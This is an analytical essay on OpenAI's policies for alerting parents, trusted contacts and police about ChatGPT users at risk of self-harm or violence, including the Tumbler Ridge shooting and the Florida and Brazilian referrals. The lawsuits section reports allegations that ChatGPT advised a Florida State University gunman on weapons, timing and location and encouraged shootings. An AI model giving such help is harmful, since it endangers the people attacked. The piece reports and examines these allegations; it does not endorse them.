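In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025), a former head of youth policy at Meta, called OpenAI unusually candid about the conflict between safety and privacy. But she questioned whether one has to be traded for the other, and suggested methods such as estimating a user's age on their own device. Her objection matters because OpenAI has to identify teenagers before it can treat them differently. It planned to predict age from how people use ChatGPT, to treat doubtful cases as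 minors and, in some places, to ask for identification. Adults therefore give up some privacy so that OpenAI can protect children. Altman conceded this about identity checks but thought the trade worthwhile. In a harsher commentary for TribLive, Joshua Pederson dismissed the talk of freedom as "empty moralizing" that hid a push for faster development and larger profits.

### How far the comparison with therapists and lawyers holds

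Altman was right that professional secrecy has limits. The best-known American example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him at the psychologist's request, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim or telling the police. Many states now impose some version of this duty, while others only permit a warning.

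Lawyers have more discretion. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may reveal what is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Some states require disclosure in certain cases.

| | Therapist in the US | Lawyer in the US | OpenAI's stated position, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to another person | Must act in many states, may act in others | May disclose; must in some states | May tell the police |
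| Client or user at risk of suicide | May break confidence to protect the patient | May disclose if death is reasonably certain | Adults: no police referral. Teenagers: parents, then authorities |
| Court demands the conversation | Can usually refuse | Can usually refuse | Must comply if the demand is valid |

OpenAI's policy on threats to others resembles the professional rules for therapists. The comparison supports the policy, because a company that wants a therapist's privileges for its product can reasonably accept the responsibilities that come with them. OpenAI was more protective of secrecy in cases of adult suicide than a therapist, who may call for emergency help or start the process of committing a patient to hospital.

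The comparison with doctors and therapists also fails in other ways. No doctor runs software over every patient's words to look for crimes. A therapist does hear every word, but the patient chose to confide in the therapist, who knows the patient's history and can ask what a remark meant. An OpenAI reviewer is a stranger reading a transcript that software has flagged. Misunderstanding is therefore more likely, and OpenAI runs that risk across hundreds of millions of people.

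Altman also blurred privilege with confidentiality. Privilege limits the power of courts and others to compel disclosure, while confidentiality is a professional's separate duty not to disclose. A therapist who gossips about a patient can lose their licence or be sued. Altman asked lawmakers for privilege but proposed no equivalent duty of confidentiality. If Congress passed an AI privilege, a court might no longer be able to demand a user's chats, but OpenAI could still volunteer them to the police wherever disclosure law and its own broad privacy policy allow. The proposal would do nothing for the people who were angry in August. To match a patient's protection, lawmakers would also have to limit what OpenAI may disclose by choice, with exceptions that the company could not rewrite itself.

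### What became of the self-harm rule

OpenAI moved towards telling families first on 29 September, when *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced that parents could link their accounts to their teenagers'. If OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, trained staff review the case. If they see signs of acute distress, they alert the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false but thought this better than staying silent. It was still working out when to call the police or other emergency services, although Altman had written two weeks earlier that it "will contact the authorities".

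On 7 May 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary version for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can name one adult, who has a week to accept. When the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation. Staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without quoting the chat.

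This is a better answer to the August critics than the original policy. The user agrees in advance and chooses who will be told, the details stay private, and no armed police come to the door. But it helps only people who have already set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that the setup could be difficult for someone in crisis. Because the contact must first accept an invitation, a person who looks for the feature during a crisis may get no immediate benefit. The review target is also ambitious. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a tiny team has struggled to keep up with disturbing chats.

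The parental alerts have performed poorly in tests. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis for anything from under five minutes to an hour. In one scenario, a 14-year-old girl asked outright for a plan to end her life. None of the linked parent accounts received an alert. Older accounts, on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks, produced four alerts in all. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another after three days.

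Alerts work only for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and OpenAI told Common Sense Media that the accounts must be linked for about three hours first. That delay may explain some of the missing alerts, but several of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on a history of worrying chats than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then discloses a suicide plan may not trigger an alert.

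Alerts to parents now cover violent activity and eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm. For adults, the rule of August 2025 appears to stand. In April 2026, OpenAI described a process that tied police referrals to the risk of harm to others, and promised suicidal users crisis resources and encouragement to seek help. Its practice with teenagers is harder to establish. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown of the more than 200 referrals it made between July and September 2026. It is therefore unclear whether any of them concerned a suicidal teenager whose parents OpenAI could not reach.

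## 2026: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and a wider test for referrals

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people in February 2026, OpenAI had decided not to report her to police. That decision became public only after the shooting, and governments and bereaved families have since pressed the company to report more cases.

### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account. Staff also debated whether to tell the Canadian police but did not, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report.

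On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in the town of Tumbler Ridge. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. After the shooter's name became public, the company found a second ChatGPT account she had used, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and shared it with the police too.

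OpenAI defended its decision in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that its reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what they could see in June. She also cited the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly.

The reviewers' judgment about timing is defensible, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. It is less clear whether they were right about planning. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that the shooter had repeatedly shared detailed plans with ChatGPT. If so, the reviewers misjudged the evidence, and a looser test would not fix that. If she wrote about violence only in general terms, they applied the test correctly, but it was too narrow. OpenAI has acted on the view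 that the test was too narrow, but nobody can check that without reading the chats.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. He may be right, but local police already knew the shooter was unstable. They had been to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs, TechCrunch reported. She had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. A referral from OpenAI might have led police to treat all this as urgent, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

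The ban achieved little. It made the user aware that OpenAI had noticed her but did not alert anyone who could have intervened, and it apparently did not keep her off ChatGPT.

### Canada's response and Altman's apology

Four Canadian ministers, including those for AI, public safety and justice, met OpenAI on 24 February. Canadian officials warned of regulation if the company did not change. Two days later O'Leary promised Solomon a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of how sensitive the automated flags for violence should be. OpenAI would also work with the government and experts on its referral criteria, taking account of "the Canadian context".

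In April Sam Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, for the German broadcaster DW). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The apology went further than the February letter, which had explained the decision without expressing regret.

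The family of a girl seriously injured in the shooting has sued OpenAI for negligence. Other victims' families have also sued, and British Columbia has hired lawyers for a possible suit of its own, according to The Asia Business Daily. To win, the families would generally have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used its product, and that a report would probably have changed what happened. The second point is contestable because the police already knew about the shooter from the fire. A ruling for the families could still have a wide effect, because OpenAI has treated referrals as its own choice and the ruling would establish that failing to make one can be unlawful.

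### What the new test changes

OpenAI has changed what its reviewers accept as evidence of a threat, though the wording of its test has barely changed. In 2025 reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning, and they now look for a credible and imminent risk.

| | Account reviewed in June 2025 | Criteria described in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies a referral | "Credible and imminent planning" | "Imminent and credible risk" |
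| Target, means and timing | Apparently weighed heavily | The user need not mention them |
| Difficult cases | OpenAI's reviewers decided | Mental health and behavioural experts also advise |
| The Tumbler Ridge account | Ban only | OpenAI says it would refer it |

A good reason to relax the test is that someone planning an attack doesn't need to tell a chatbot the target, method and timing. A reviewer who waits for all three details may act too late, or may identify only careless attackers.

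But requiring a target, means and timing also protected harmless users, because angry or morbid conversations usually lack those details. Suppose a 19-year-old writes for weeks about hating his old school, asks how past attackers got their guns and says that people will be sorry, but names no date or victim. The earlier test would probably have led to a ban at most, while the new one could lead to a police visit, even though he may just be lonely and morbidly fascinated by attacks. OpenAI has not told the public what reviewers should look for now that they can do without a target, means and timing.

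The word "imminent" has also become harder to interpret. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the shooter's account to police "if it were discovered today", although the attack came eight months after OpenAI found the account. Either the chats contained signs of a more immediate danger, or OpenAI now uses "imminent" for risks with no particular date. If the latter, it should drop the word, because users will take it to mean soon.

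Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the shooter's account to police. OpenAI made that judgment after the shooting, when warning signs in the transcript were much easier to see. It would also need to say how many other accounts from June 2025 it would now refer. If there are only a few, the new test looks precise, but if there are thousands, it would have caught the shooter mainly by catching nearly everyone who wrote about violence.

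OpenAI also says that the change was under way before the shooting. According to the letter, it had begun working on the criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" and had already altered its procedure. This suggests that the company had noticed the weakness itself. If the new criteria were in use before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. It says it would have referred this account under those criteria, but there is no mention in the letter of any review of earlier bans.

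OpenAI published the wider criteria in April, two months after describing them to a minister. During those two months, users whose chats it reviewed had only the 2025 wording to rely on.

### The Florida and Brazilian cases

In October 2026 OpenAI said its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports of two cases, as Rijo noted.

One appears to be the case of a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida. From March 2026 he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend, according to the police affidavit described in the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). He wrote that he would wait by her car until she came back from volleyball practice and shoot her. He also said he would kill her before the end of the month and that he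 had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*.

OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which alerted the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in May. Deputies found the woman and learned that she had been receiving anonymous, threatening texts. She had kept the texts, and detectives matched details in them to the man. They arrested him that month.

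On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, which spares him a formal conviction, and gave him eight years' probation, two of them with an ankle monitor. He must have a mental health evaluation and may not own weapons or contact the woman (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). His lawyer said he had never owned the guns.

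This case is the best evidence that referrals can help. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but he was already terrorising her, and the referral brought the police to her door. The referral may have come late. The chats that reached the sheriff's office covered about two months, and it is unclear how soon OpenAI's systems flagged them.

In the Brazilian case, OpenAI gave the FBI information about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, and the FBI passed it to the Brazilian authorities. Accounts of what he wrote differ. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that he wanted to hire a hit man to kill both him and his eight-year-old son. Rijo, relying on a Kyrgyz site's summary of a BBC report, writes that police accused him of discussing plans to kill the boy and attack police officers. Police arrested him on 19 June, one day before he allegedly meant to act, according to Bahia Notícias'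 *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*. He spent 54 days in custody. By 13 August he was free, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

Neither case does much to justify the wider test, because OpenAI could probably have referred both under the criteria it used in June 2025. The Florida man named his target, his weapons and a deadline, and the Brazilian allegedly had a target and a date. OpenAI has not pointed to a case that would support the change, in which someone left out such details and the police then found that person to be dangerous.

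### Why the missing replies matter

In both cases, investigators reportedly received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The Palm Beach Post reported this about the Florida logs, in a passage Berrien quotes in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, and the Brazilian's lawyer makes the same complaint.

Police can misread a user's messages if they don't see ChatGPT's replies. In a hypothetical case, they read the message "Yes, on Saturday, with the knife." This would be alarming if ChatGPT had asked whether the user really meant to hurt his brother, but harmless if it had asked when the villain in his novel should strike. The replies would also show whether the chatbot tried to calm the user, played along or suggested the next step. A man who agrees to a plan that a chatbot proposed may still be dangerous, but he is a different kind of suspect from one who already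 had the plan.

The gap did limited damage in Florida, where the deputy who read the logs saw rehearsal and planning in them and the police had the texts to the woman as separate evidence. It could matter much more in Brazil, where the investigation centres on the messages. Experts there stressed the need to see the whole conversation, according to the BBC News Brasil report *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026).

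OpenAI should send police both sides of any exchange it refers, because they need the surrounding conversation at least as much as its own reviewers do. It may have left out ChatGPT's replies to disclose as little as possible, but that is a weak reason, since the replies are usually less private than the user's own words and can help clear the user. The company also has an interest in leaving them out, because they are the part of the record that could embarrass it.

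### More than 200 referrals, and how many may be wrong

In August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell The Washington Post how many users the company had reported. On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear whether the wider test has led to more reports. It also did not say which countries the referrals went to, what kinds of threat they concerned or how many led to arrests. The figure does not cover the Florida and Brazilian cases, in which the arrests took place in May and June.

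The most important missing figure is how often the threats OpenAI identifies are real. Human review removes most of a classifier's false alarms, but the rest can still outnumber the real threats, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose ChatGPT has 1 billion users and 100 of them are planning violence. A classifier catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else, which is about 1 million people. Human reviewers then keep all 99 real cases and clear 99.9 per cent of the people wrongly flagged, leaving about 1,000 innocent users. OpenAI would refer 1,099 people to police, and 99 of them, or 9 per cent, would be planning violence.

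Suppose stricter reviewers require a target, a means and a time. They keep only 60 of the real cases, but also only 200 innocent people.

| Invented example | Real cases referred | Innocent users referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter test | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Wider test | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

The wider test finds 39 more people who are planning violence, but it also sends the police to 800 more who are not, or about 20 innocent people for each extra plotter. Many people would accept that if officers knocked, talked for ten minutes and left, but far fewer would if officers came through the door with rifles.

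OpenAI's actual total of more than 200 referrals is far below the 1,099 under the example's wider test and close to the 260 under the stricter one. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*, so 200 referrals in a quarter is roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. The small total limits the harm, since 200 referrals cannot send the police to 1,000 innocent people, but it does not measure how accurate the referrals are. About 18 of the 200 would be right at the 9 per cent rate of the example's wider test, but nearly all could be right if OpenAI's reviewers are much better than the invented ones.

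Real cases are also harder to judge than the example. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, a man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and a police tactical unit arrested him on 3 April 2026. Police found no weapon at his home, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only put questions to an AI. He had a psychiatric history and was hospitalised against his will after his time in custody. Particle News credits American investigators with detecting the exchange, so it is unclear whether OpenAI referred him. The alert may have helped a sick man or sent armed police after someone who was never going to act, and a count of referrals would not show which.

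### Lawsuits and civil liberties

Most of the legal pressure on OpenAI is to report more. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on weapons, timing and location. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, saying it "knew this would happen" (Fortune, 2026). Her complaint alleges that the company either ignored the warning signs or never built the means to recognise them, according to *Widow Alleges ChatGPT Encouraged Florida State Shooting* (Mealey's, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

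Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April and demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten others, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The state sued the company on 1 June, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged shootings and contributed to planning them, according to CNN Chile.

In California, a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who had used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked. Her lawyer said the court had done in under a day "what OpenAI refused to do for months", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

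Not all of these suits ask for referrals. Several are mainly about what ChatGPT told violent people, which a company can fix without reporting anyone. But a referral is the easiest way for OpenAI to show that it did something. If it misses an attacker, the victims are identifiable and they or their families can sue, whereas a wrongly reported user may never learn why the police came and would struggle to prove a loss. OpenAI therefore has a much stronger legal reason to lower its threshold for referrals than to keep it high.

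Civil-liberties lawyers are concerned about how much chats reveal. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Washington Post that chat logs were like a "window into the soul", because they record the background and the exchange as well as the question. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects AI to open much more of people's lives to the police. Both were speaking about police access in general, but a lower threshold for referrals strengthens their concern.

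In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches but generally not a private company's voluntary searches of its own service. OpenAI can therefore send the FBI months of a person's private writing before any judge has reviewed the case. If a detective wanted the same chats without an emergency, OpenAI would ask for a warrant. For referrals, OpenAI's own threshold replaces a judge's review, and the company has made that threshold more flexible without publishing the criteria. Governments are also starting to influence those criteria, as Canada's ministers did in February, which makes it harder to describe the searches as purely private.

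Fear of a police visit might keep suicidal users from speaking openly, and it could do the same to people with violent thoughts who would never act on them. Switching to a competitor may not help, because Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company referred a Florida woman who had used its chatbot Claude like a "diary".

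### The promised Community Safety Report

OpenAI's announcement of 30 October also included measures that do not involve the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even when they show no violent intent. These limits will frustrate some students and historians, but wrongly refusing a request harms a user far less than wrongly referring them to the police.

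In the same post, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples, "relevant data" and an explanation of how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence. OpenAI has not said which data. As Rijo pointed out, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

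To show whether the wider test works, OpenAI would have to publish how many referrals led police to a real danger, how many did not, and how many it would have made under the old criteria. Police forces would have to tell it what they found. The figures would also have to include referrals from before July 2026, because the new criteria had been in use for months by then.
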